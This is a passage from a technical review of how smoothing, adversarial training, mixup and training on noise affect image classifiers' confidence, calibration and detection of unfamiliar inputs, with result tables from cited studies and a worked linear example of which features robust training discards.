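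Agreement generally fell as colour images got farther from the training data. The choice of distance also mattered. In another version of the experiment, a separate network first converted each image into learned features, and both the smoothing and the distance used those features. In this version, agreement on CIFAR-10 was 82% with ordinary training and between 82% and 85% with smoothing, so smoothing made little difference.

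### Accuracy and the shape of the smoothed region

The distance from a training example to other classes varies with direction, which a ball can't account for. Yang and colleagues therefore tried to smooth the network around each training example over all the points closer to it than to any example of another class. A network that was perfectly smooth over these regions would give every input the label of its nearest training example. The exact regions have too many sides to use in training, so they tried three approximations. The first was a region computed from a random subset of the other classes' examples, the second was an ellipsoid fitted to nearby examples of other classes, and the third was a ball that reached halfway to the nearest such example. They also shrank each region to make training easier.

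The table gives test accuracy on the remaining classes and agreement with the nearest label on the missing class. These networks were trained without data augmentation.

| Smoothed region | Accuracy, no airplanes | Agreement on airplanes | Accuracy, no deer | Agreement on deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 36.2% | 88.6% | 22.2% |
| Fixed ball (TRADES) | 66.0% | 52.0% | 64.3% | 35.5% |
| Halfway ball | 61.8% | 53.0% | 66.4% | 31.7% |
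| Ellipsoid | 61.3% | 47.2% | 48.1% | 40.9% |
| Random subset | 65.8% | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.7% |

All of the smoothed networks agreed with the nearest label more often than the ordinary network did, but no shape was consistently best. Smoothing reduced accuracy by 22 to 41 points on CIFAR-10 and by at most about 4 points on MNIST. The large losses on CIFAR-10 make the result harder to interpret, because a network that fits its training data poorly may have a simpler boundary for that reason alone.

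A network can show higher agreement without being better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Yang and colleagues prove that detecting such inputs can require far more data than giving points the nearest label. In their example, each class has common regions that produce nearly all its training examples and neighbouring rare regions that produce a small fraction $\varepsilon$. With $C$ classes, about $C \log C$ examples are enough to see every common region, and so to give nearby points the nearest label. Telling whether a point in a rare region is familiar takes on the order of $C/\varepsilon$ examples. For 10 classes and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, these are about 23 and 10,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

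The experiments measured only which label a network chose. Multiplying all of its logits by ten would change its confidence but leave every figure in both tables unchanged. For an image from an unseen class, the label of the nearest training image is always wrong. If a photograph of an airplane is closest to a training image of a ship, the answer "ship" counts as agreement, whether the network's confidence in it is 30% or 99.9%.

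### Confidence after adversarial training

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compares the confidence of 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with that of ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. The adversarially trained networks were generally less confident in both their correct and incorrect answers.

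On unchanged CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary networks had a reported mean calibration error of 0.67, and the adversarially trained ones had 0.19. The first figure is too large to be the expected calibration error defined earlier. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are right about 95% of the time, so even with 100% confidence on every image, the average gap between confidence and accuracy would be only about 0.05. The paper's formula also allows other ways of combining the gaps, including keeping only the largest, which may explain the figure. The comparison is therefore better evidence that confidence fell than of the size of the drop.

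Adversarial training may lower confidence in general, not just on unfamiliar inputs, because it fits the network's probabilities to attacked images, which the network misclassifies more often than unchanged ones. Confidence that matches the network's accuracy on attacked images would be too low for unchanged ones.

The tests of error detection fit that explanation. On unchanged images, confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones about equally well in both groups of networks. It did so clearly better in the adversarially trained networks under projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack that follows the network's gradients and is commonly used in adversarial training. Under this attack, the ordinary networks were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that errors were about equally detectable in both groups on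 common corruptions and under a different attack based on random search. They suspect that adversarial training overfits to the kind of attack it uses.

None of their test images came from an unseen class. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested images from unseen classes on a larger scale. They applied 21 detection scores to 56 ResNet-50 networks, trained on ImageNet in different ways, using eight sets of unfamiliar images. The network trained with the original method had an accuracy of 76.19%, and most of the less accurate networks were adversarially trained. Among networks no more accurate than this one, lower accuracy went with a lower AUROC (a rank correlation of 0.38), most steeply for scores based on confidence.

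Krumpl and colleagues also report that adversarial training shrinks the margins between logits. Smaller margins mean lower confidence, but if they shrink on familiar images too, familiar and unfamiliar images may be no easier to separate.

An attacker can also target the detection score. *HALO* (2025) illustrates this with a two-dimensional example containing two classes and a region of outliers. Even when training included the outliers, adding the TRADES penalty to the familiar examples did not reliably protect detection from small changes. The paper argues that training must include attacks on both the familiar examples and the outliers.

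### Mixup and the space between examples

Mixup smooths the network along the lines that connect pairs of training examples. It combines two images $x_i$ and $x_j$, and their labels, in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. With only those two classes, the cross-entropy is lowest when the logit gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, so a larger gap increases the loss. With an unmixed label, a larger gap always reduces the loss. The proportion $\lambda$ is drawn at random from a Beta distribution with parameter $\alpha$. Small values of $\alpha$ mostly produce images dominated by one original, while large values produce nearly even blends.

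*On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019) found that moderate mixup lowered the expected calibration error of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 0.023 to 0.019. With $\alpha = 1$, the error rose to 0.1 because the network became underconfident. *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also found that mixup does not guarantee calibrated probabilities.

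Mixing the labels matters more for calibration than mixing the images. When Thulasidasan and colleagues blended images but gave each blend the full label of the closer original, blending no longer improved calibration.

They also trained a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on the ten classes of the STL-10 photograph dataset. Mixup raised the AUROC from 80.6% to 83.3% on images from unseen ImageNet classes, and from 73.3% to 95.9% on random noise. Mixup also made the network noticeably less confident on both kinds of image, so it improved the level of confidence as well as the ranking.

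Every mixed image is a weighted average of two training images, so mixup never trains a network on anything outside the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training images. To test networks outside the hull, Thulasidasan and colleagues moved test images increasingly far in random directions. The ordinary network's confidence fell and then quickly recovered, while the mixup network's confidence declined gradually, along with its accuracy. At a distance where the ordinary network's accuracy was no better than chance, the mixup network still classified about 25% of images correctly.

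That decline probably would not continue forever. VGG-16 is a ReLU network, and Hein and colleagues' argument extends to any straight path, so confidence should eventually rise towards 1. Mixup can move that rise beyond the tested range without preventing it.

### When mixup makes detection worse

Pinto and colleagues found that mixup made unfamiliar images harder to detect. They trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and used entropy as the uncertainty score. The last column of the table shows results for RegMixup, their modified version of mixup. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller set of ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-O contains objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

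| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary | Mixup | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.6% | 83.2% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.0% | 87.5% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 86.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.1% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 79.7% | 78.7% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 81.0% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
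| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.1% |

Their explanation is that ordinary mixup almost never trains on an unmixed image. Accuracy is usually best when $\alpha$ is about 0.2, so most training images are one photograph with a faint trace of another, and their labels are slightly mixed too. The network learns to be less than certain about everything, including ordinary test images, so its uncertainty on familiar images overlaps more with its uncertainty on unfamiliar ones.

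This is compatible with the lower confidence that Thulasidasan and colleagues observed. Whether AUROC improves depends on how much confidence drops for unfamiliar images compared with familiar ones. The two studies used different networks and datasets, and the largest gain in the earlier one was on random noise, which its ordinary network detected poorly.

RegMixup restores the unmixed images. Its loss adds the cross-entropy on an original image to the cross-entropy on a blend:

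$$\ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \eta\,\ell(f(\tilde{x}_i), \tilde{y}_i).$$

Pinto and colleagues used $\eta = 1$, which gives the two terms equal weight. With this setting, the best $\alpha$ was 10 or 20, so most blends contained between about 40% and 60% of each image. The network learns to assign high confidence to the originals and low confidence to images about halfway between them. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose from 96.1% with ordinary training to 97.5%.

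A near-even blend of a truck image and a frog image looks like neither, so RegMixup works partly by training the classifier on artificial unfamiliar images, which is related to training on noise. This may be why it does better than methods that only smooth predictions close to the data.

On ImageNet-O, however, all three methods were only slightly better than chance. ImageNet-O is unusually hard for them because its creators selected images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, and Pinto and colleagues also used a ResNet-50. Still, the result shows that a network can be uncertain between training images but confident about particular unfamiliar objects.

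The 2026 comparison by Krumpl and colleagues supports the concern about ordinary mixup on ImageNet. They found that aggressive training methods, including mixup and CutMix (which pastes part of one image into another), compress the network's features and narrow the range of its highest logits, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Among models at least as accurate as the original ResNet-50, AUROC tended to fall as accuracy rose, but only weakly (rank correlation $-0.08$).

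These training methods generally hurt detection scores based on the logits or particular activation patterns more than scores based on the geometry or statistics of the features. Mixup can therefore make confidence less useful as a warning while leaving other information in the network intact.

### Mixing hidden activations

In *Manifold Mixup*, Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018) apply the same idea inside the network. For each training batch, they choose a random layer, which may be the input itself. They run two sets of images up to that layer, blend their activations and labels, and pass the result through the remaining layers. Training then updates the layers both before and after the blend.

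On a small problem with two interlocking spirals, ordinary training produced an irregular decision boundary and high confidence almost everywhere, including far from the spirals. Manifold mixup produced a smoother boundary and broad regions of low confidence between the classes' hidden activations.

Verma and colleagues explain this partly through flattening, in which the activations of each class vary in fewer directions. In an idealised analysis with a layer of $D$ units and $d$ classes, where $D$ is at least $d-1$, each class can occupy a flat region with only $D-d+1$ dimensions. With ten classes and nine units, each class would shrink to a single point. In networks trained on MNIST, the combined size of all but the largest direction of variation in the first hidden layer was 78.7 with ordinary training, 66.9 with ordinary mixup and 41.0 with manifold mixup. If the classes fill less of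 the activation space, the network is more likely to have low confidence at a randomly chosen point between them.

However, unfamiliar images do not fall at random points in that space. The digits that Pearce and colleagues' network classified as ankle boots have activations that already lie within the region of a class, so low confidence between classes would not help with inputs like these.

The experiments on altered images measured accuracy, not confidence. On CIFAR-100 images rotated by up to 40 degrees, manifold mixup raised accuracy from 33.8% to 42.1%. It raised accuracy from 19.3% to 45.3% on strongly zoomed-out images, but lowered it from 12.7% to 11.5% on the most zoomed-in images. All of these images showed familiar classes, and the main experiments did not include unseen classes.

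Manifold mixup also provided limited protection against attacks. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy against a single-step attack from 36.3% to 77.5%, but Verma and colleagues found no significant improvement against stronger multi-step attacks. They point out that the method moves the boundary only in directions that lead towards other examples.

Manifold mixup's effect on calibration varied in tests by Thulasidasan and colleagues. After 200 passes through CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 had a calibration error of 0.22 with manifold mixup and 0.047 with ordinary mixup. The manifold mixup error fell to 0.06 after 2,000 passes. A larger network trained for 2,000 passes on CIFAR-10 reached 0.007, so some of the difference may come from manifold mixup needing longer training.

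### A target confidence that falls with distance

Standard adversarial training requires high confidence in the correct class throughout each ball. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, suggest that it fails outside the ball because high confidence can't be sensibly extended to arbitrary inputs. Their method instead makes the target less certain as the perturbed image gets farther from the original.

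Each training batch is half unchanged images and half attacked ones. The attack searches within a radius $\epsilon$ for the change $\delta$ that gives the highest confidence in any wrong class. The target for the attacked image is

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\,y + \bigl(1-\lambda(\delta)\bigr)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho},$$

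where $y$ gives all the probability to the correct class, $K$ is the number of classes and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. At the edge of the ball, the target gives every class the same probability.

Stutz and colleagues used $\rho = 10$, which makes the target for the correct class fall quickly with distance from the original image. With ten classes, that target is 100% at the image, 41% at a tenth of the radius and 10.1% at half the radius. For their colour images, a tenth of the radius was 0.003 per pixel value, less than one brightness level out of 256. The method therefore makes confidence change steeply near the data, the opposite of smoothing. Near the edge of the ball the target is almost flat, and the network can extend that flat, uncertain prediction outwards.

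The classifier can reject attacked images instead of classifying them because its confidence on them is low. Stutz and colleagues set a confidence threshold that accepted 99% of correctly classified, unchanged images. To test inputs far from the data, they started from random noise and used an attack to raise the network's confidence within a small radius of that noise. The table shows the percentage of these images that passed the threshold.

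| Training | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 87.1% | 83.3% |
| Adversarial, half of each batch | 100% | 86.3% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial, whole batch | 100% | 81.0% | 72.5% |
| TRADES | 100% | not tested | 76.2% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Networks trained with adversarial training or TRADES rejected few of the noise images, even though these methods had smoothed them near their training data. The network trained with confidence-calibrated training rejected all of the noise images without having trained on noise. Its accuracy was also closer to that of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, its error rate on unchanged images before any rejection was 10.1%, compared with 8.3% for ordinary training and 16.6% for adversarial training on half of each batch.

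A two-point example shows why accuracy can suffer less. Suppose 30% of the data lie at one point and 70% at another, exactly $\epsilon$ away, with a different label. Each point is inside the other's ball, so standard adversarial training trains the classifier to predict both labels at each point. The best classifier under this training always predicts the more common label and is wrong 30% of the time. Confidence-calibrated training uses an even split between the labels as the target at distance $\epsilon$, so the labels of the unchanged points decide the prediction and the error can be zero.

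The method was much less successful against attacks that started from real CIFAR-10 images. An attack succeeded if it produced a wrong answer that passed the confidence threshold. Under the kind of attack used in training, the error rate was 68.4%, compared with 62.7% for adversarial training on half of each batch and 43.5% for TRADES, which used a larger network. When the attacker could change each pixel value by twice as much, the error rate rose to 92.4%, so the network's low confidence did not reliably extend even to just outside the ball.

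The results on SVHN were better, with an error rate of 39.1% compared with 56.0% for adversarial training. But the strongest single attack succeeded on only 23.6% of images, and the 39.1% figure came from combining many attacks and starting points, so a more thorough search might find further failures.

The perfect results on distant inputs also come only from tests on noise with valid pixel values. The tests included no photographs of unseen classes. A network that has learned to be uncertain about small adversarial changes may still be confident about such photographs because they contain familiar features.

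## Which features smoothing removes and which it leaves

A smoothed network's confidence on a photograph of an unseen class depends on which features it still uses. Adversarial training makes some features useless and leaves others almost intact. For a linear classifier, a short calculation shows which features fall into each group.

### The selection rule

Suppose the label $y$ is 1 or $-1$, feature $x_i$ has mean $\eta_i y$ with $\eta_i$ positive, and the classifier's score is the sum of $w_i x_i$ with no negative weights. An attacker may change each input value by up to $\epsilon$. The worst attack moves every value by $\epsilon$ against the label, so the correct class's average lead becomes

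$$\sum_i w_i(\eta_i - \epsilon).$$

If a feature's signal $\eta_i$ is below $\epsilon$, any weight on the feature reduces this lead, so the best robust classifier ignores it. If the signal is above $\epsilon$, some weight on the feature helps. This rule is exact for a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy when the features are independent given the label.

Whether smoothing removes a feature depends only on the size of its signal in each input value, not on whether the feature causes the label or merely accompanies the label in the training data.

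### A case with three kinds of feature

The example based on Tsipras and colleagues' model has 10,000 weak features, each with a signal of 0.03. We can add a spurious background feature with a signal of 3 and an object feature with a signal of 2. Every feature has variance 1. The average of the weak features, rescaled to variance 1, also has a signal of 3, so the weak features together predict the label exactly as well as the background does.

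The best ordinary classifier weights each feature by twice its signal. For an input from class 1, the weak features together contribute an average of 18 to the log-odds, the background 18 and the object 8.

With $\epsilon = 0.06$, the best robust classifier gives the weak features no weight. The background still has a signal of 2.94 and the object 1.94, so the background's weight falls only from 6 to 5.88 and the object's from 4 to 3.88. With the weak features gone, the background's share of the average log-odds rises from 41% to 69%.

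The table gives average log-odds in favour of class 1. A value of 4.6 corresponds to 99% confidence.

| Input | Ordinary | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input of class 1 | 44.0 | 25.4 |
| The same input after the worst attack | 7.4 | 24.8 |
| Input of neither class; a new camera adds 0.1 to every value | 61.0 | 1.0 |
| Class 1 background with no object | 18.0 | 17.6 |
| Class 1 object on the other class's background | 8.0 | $-9.9$ |

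Robust training almost removes the effect of the new camera but hardly changes the answer for an empty background. In the last row, it creates a confident error. The weak features there belong to the object, and the ordinary classifier uses them to outweigh the background. Without them, accuracy on such inputs falls from 80% to 8%.

A larger $\epsilon$ increases the background's relative weight further, because subtracting the same amount from both signals reduces the smaller one by a larger proportion. At $\epsilon = 1$ the background gets twice the object's weight instead of 1.5 times. At $\epsilon = 2.5$ the robust classifier ignores the object but still uses the background.

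If the object had the larger signal, the same subtraction would favour the object. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, identify when each outcome occurs. They fitted a linear classifier, shifted every training example against its label, and fitted a second classifier to the shifted data. They then tested both on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label.

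The second classifier did worse when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature separated the classes better than the real one. It could do better when the correlation was moderate or the real feature separated the classes better, provided the attack limited the change to each value separately. Ordinary adversarial training gave the same pattern. The experiments used only linear classifiers on artificial two-dimensional data, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real images.

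### How the attack's limit changes the result

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, compare three norms for limiting how much an attacker can change an input. The $\ell_\infty$ norm limits the change to each value separately, the $\ell_2$ norm limits the length of the whole change, and the $\ell_1$ norm limits the sum of the absolute changes.

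They study a linear model with weights $\theta$ that predicts a number $Y$ from Gaussian inputs $X$. Only the core features determine $Y$, apart from noise, but the spurious features are correlated with them. Under an $\ell_p$ attack of size $\epsilon$, the largest squared error is

$$\bigl(|Y - \theta \cdot X| + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\bigr)^2, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1.$$

Their Theorem 1 averages this over the data. If $\sigma$ is the root mean squared error without an attack, the adversarial loss is

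$$\left(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\right)\sigma^2 + \left(\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\right)^2.$$

The attack therefore acts as a penalty on the weights, and the model can reduce that penalty by using spurious features. Suppose one core feature and three spurious features always have equal values in the training data. A weight of 0.25 on each of the four gives the same predictions on that data as a weight of 1 on the core feature alone, but with a smaller penalty.

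| Attack limit | Norm of the weights | Core feature only | Spread over four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | Largest weight | 1 | 0.25 |
| $\ell_2$ | Length | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 |

Under the first two limits, spreading the weight forces the attacker to divide a fixed budget among more features. Spreading it doesn't help under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, because the attacker can change every feature by the full amount. Using a spurious feature does help under this limit if the feature has a larger scale. If its values were three times those of the core feature, a weight of 1/3 on it would give the same predictions and cut the $\ell_\infty$ penalty to a third.

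Moayeri and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. Larger $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks shifted weight to the spurious features, while $\ell_\infty$ attacks did so only after the researchers scaled those features up. When they disrupted the correlation between the spurious features and the label, models that used all the features lost more accuracy than models restricted to the core ones.

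The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, as an object and its background do, so it does not cover cases where the spurious feature is the colour of the object itself.

### Backgrounds in image benchmarks

Moayeri and colleagues then compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, half trained with $\ell_2$ attacks and half with $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with ordinary networks of the same architectures (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50). On ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, they measured how much accuracy fell when a random background replaced one from the object's own class. On Waterbirds, they retrained only the final layer and compared accuracy on usual and unusual backgrounds. The table gives the number of networks that lost more accuracy than their ordinary counterpart.

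| Test | $\ell_2$ training | $\ell_\infty$ training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The effect generally grew with the size of the training attack. A ResNet-50 trained with the largest $\ell_2$ attack lost 18.9% of its ImageNet-9 accuracy when the backgrounds were randomized, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

These networks are also less accurate in general. The same robust ResNet-50 scored 56.1% on ordinary ImageNet images, against 75.8% for the standard version, and a network that recognises objects poorly may rely on the background for that reason alone. Moayeri and colleagues examined this with two more test sets. On corrupted ImageNet images, whose backgrounds still match their objects, robust networks lost accuracy roughly in proportion to their lower ImageNet accuracy. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects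 in unusual positions and settings, they lost more than this proportion. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and the object's rotation, so backgrounds may not account for all of the extra loss.

The $\ell_\infty$ results are close to an even split, and in some cases this training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues say their theory does not explain those cases. Wang and colleagues' analysis may explain them, since it predicts an improvement when the correlation is moderate or the object is easier to separate.

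In another test of the selection rule, Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green according to their class, raising one colour channel by 0.25, or about 64 brightness levels out of 256, and trained networks on them in the ordinary way. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. A small attack cannot easily reverse a spurious feature that large, so using it makes a network more robust.

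Adversarial training may not be the main influence on how much a network uses backgrounds. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites earlier work on ImageNet that found the training data mattered more than the training method.

The background result also suggests that smoothed networks in the nearest-category experiments may agree with the label of the nearest training image partly because they rely on the background. A background often covers most of a photograph's pixels, so the nearest training image by pixel distance will often have a similar one.

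### When the true class changes but the answer does not

At $\epsilon = 2.5$ in the three-feature example, the attack is large enough to reverse the object feature, and the robust classifier no longer responds to the object. Researchers call this excessive invariance, meaning the input changes to a different class but the classifier's answer stays the same.

Ordinary networks have this problem too. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an invertible network, so they could reconstruct an input exactly from its final activations. They combined the logits of one ImageNet photograph with the remaining activations of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the first one's probabilities for all 1,000 classes. The network was therefore as confident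 in the first photograph's class as before, even though the new image showed something else.

Smoothing can make this worse. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) give the extreme case of a classifier that has the same output for every input, so no attack can change it, but it is useless. They also describe an MNIST classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, with a cut-off at 0.5. Small changes rarely move a pixel across the cut-off, so the classifier is very robust to them. But a stroke drawn at brightness 0.49 disappears, even if a person can see that it turns a 1 into a 4. The images with and without the stroke become identical after this step, so the classifier gives both the same label with the same confidence.

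Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested how often small changes to an image alter the label people give it. For each of 100 MNIST digits, they found the most similar training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the digit towards it without changing any pixel by more than a fixed limit. Forty people then labelled the results. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label. At a limit of 0.3, 21% of the alterations succeeded, and at 0.4, 37% did. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within the 0.4 limit, 88% of the edits succeeded.

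The researchers tested networks on the altered digits that people now labeled differently. With alterations limited to 0.3, an ordinary ResNet-18 gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. These percentages come from only about 20 digits, but agreement with people also fell steadily as the researchers increased the training radius.

One of the networks was mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate on the test set under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human judges on only about 60%. It agreed with them on 12% of the hand-edited digits. The guarantee holds, but its accuracy is measured against the original label, even when the change has turned the digit into a different one.

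Such a network can still do well on the test set because the data contain predictive features with very large signals. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and small changes do not alter that number much. Tramèr and colleagues model this with one feature of size 0.5 that defines the class and another of size 1 that happens to match the class in a cleaned-up dataset. Their result follows from the selection rule, because training at a radius between 0.5 and 1 removes the smaller feature, which defines the class, and keeps the larger, accidental one.

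Random rotations and shifts during training made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained at large radii still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did. The problem is clearest on MNIST, where networks can withstand very large changes. Changes within the usual limits for photographs, such as 4/255 per colour value, rarely alter what a picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same trade-off on photographs once networks become robust to larger changes.

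All of these experiments with judges measured labels, not confidence, but the TRADES loss gives a reason to expect confident errors. If the ball around a training image contains an image of another class, the loss pushes the network to give both images the same confident answer.

### Whether robust networks use the features people use

Several findings suggest that adversarial training improves a network's features. Tsipras and colleagues report that robust networks' representations align better with human perception. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that robust ImageNet networks often did better than ordinary ones after adaptation to other tasks, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. There is also evidence that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture. *An Extended Study of Human-like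 Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) traces this shift to the spatial frequencies the networks use.

This is compatible with the selection rule, because fine texture often consists of small changes in pixel values, whereas an object's outline can involve large ones. Removing small signals would therefore favour shape, but also large backgrounds. Better transfer to a new task doesn't show that a network ignores backgrounds, since background features may be useful in that task.

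The shift towards shape is also incomplete. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), an adversarially trained network's preference for shape over texture remained well below the human range. Its internal representations, like an ordinary network's, grouped images mainly by scene rather than by object shape.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and searched for images to which two of them gave different labels, each with high probability. They produced the candidates with an image generator trained on ImageNet, so that the search could not return visual noise. Sixty people then chose between the two classifiers' labels for the resulting 1,008 images, with ten judgments per image.

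The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. The classifiers predicted it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, but their average had to be near 50% because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so exactly one matched each person's choice. The fairer comparison is with 17 other robust classifiers that were not used in the search. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

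These figures cover only adversarially trained networks, so they do not show whether ordinary ones would agree with people less. An earlier study by Golan and colleagues, which Reznik and colleagues describe, suggests they would. When an ordinary network and a robust one disagreed about an image, people tended to agree with the robust one. People often could not recognise the images on which two robust networks disagreed, as with the fooling images of 2014.

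Two robust classifiers gave each of the 1,008 images different labels with high probability, so at least one classifier was confidently wrong on each image. Like the fooling images, however, these images came from a deliberate search.

### Which confident errors should become rarer

Smoothing should reduce confident errors that come from many small changes with a shared sign. Such changes include most small adversarial changes and the faint patterns that a new camera adds to every image. For the same reason, smoothing should weaken a network's response to faint grey in the corners of a digit image, if the attacks used in training change those pixels.

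Smoothing should do much less to prevent confident errors on an empty landscape. The water and land backgrounds that led the Waterbirds networks to predict "waterbird" or "landbird" differ by far more than a few brightness levels, so an attack of the usual size cannot remove the difference. The same applies to an unfamiliar animal that shares large, visible features with a familiar one. Confident errors may even become more common for familiar objects on unusual backgrounds, particularly after $\ell_2$ adversarial training on data with a strong correlation between background and label.

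Adversarial training also tends to lower confidence on all images, which could hide this difference. A direct test would match ordinary and adversarially trained networks for average confidence on familiar photographs, then compare them on empty landscapes and on images with a faint added pattern. If the selection rule carries over to deep networks, adversarial training should lower confidence much more on the images with the faint pattern than on the landscapes.

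## Training and designing networks to be uncertain away from the data

A fix aimed at one cause of confident errors also tests whether that cause is responsible for them. If a network is confident about noise because training never constrained its output there, training it to be uncertain on noise should lower its confidence. The same training should make little difference to its confidence about an unseen animal if that confidence comes from features the animal shares with a familiar one.

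### Uniform predictions on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed two ways to train on noise. The first, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of each training batch with noise images and minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\ln p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\max_k\, \ln p_k(z)\Bigr],$$

where $x_i$ is a training image with label $y_i$, $z$ is a noise image and $\lambda = 1$. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy. The second is the average logarithm of the confidence on noise, which is lowest when every class gets the same probability.

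The second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), searches around each noise image for the point with the highest confidence and trains on that point instead. Its second term is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\;\max_k\, \ln p_k(u)\Bigr].$$

With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the search can change each pixel value by up to 30% of the full brightness range.

Hein and colleagues made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images, and the other half from random values. They then blurred all of the images, which produced broad patches of similar colour, and stretched the contrast.

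The table gives the mean maximal confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10. "Adversarial noise" means noise images altered, within the same limit but using a longer search, to raise the network's confidence.

| Test images | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
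| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Adversarial examples | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

The results on adversarial noise are the best evidence that the scores are steep and unconstrained. CEDA lowered confidence on noise images to the minimum of 10%, but a search near those same images found inputs with 98.5% confidence. ACET also trained on inputs near the noise images, and almost all of the excess confidence disappeared without any loss of accuracy.

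Neither method lowered confidence on CIFAR-100 images or photographs of classrooms. The shared-feature explanation predicts this, because noise contains few of the features that photographs of unseen classes share with photographs of familiar ones.

The result depends on what the network was trained to classify. When Hein and colleagues trained on house numbers instead, ACET lowered confidence on images of classrooms from 72.2% to 14.8% and on CIFAR-10 photographs from 73.2% to 43.5%. Photographs probably share fewer features with digits than with other photographs.

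ACET also lowered confidence on adversarial examples, although it used none in training. This fits the idea that many of them lie off the training manifold. But the AUROC for distinguishing them from familiar images was only 51.2%, so a large share of them must have had higher confidence than a typical familiar image.

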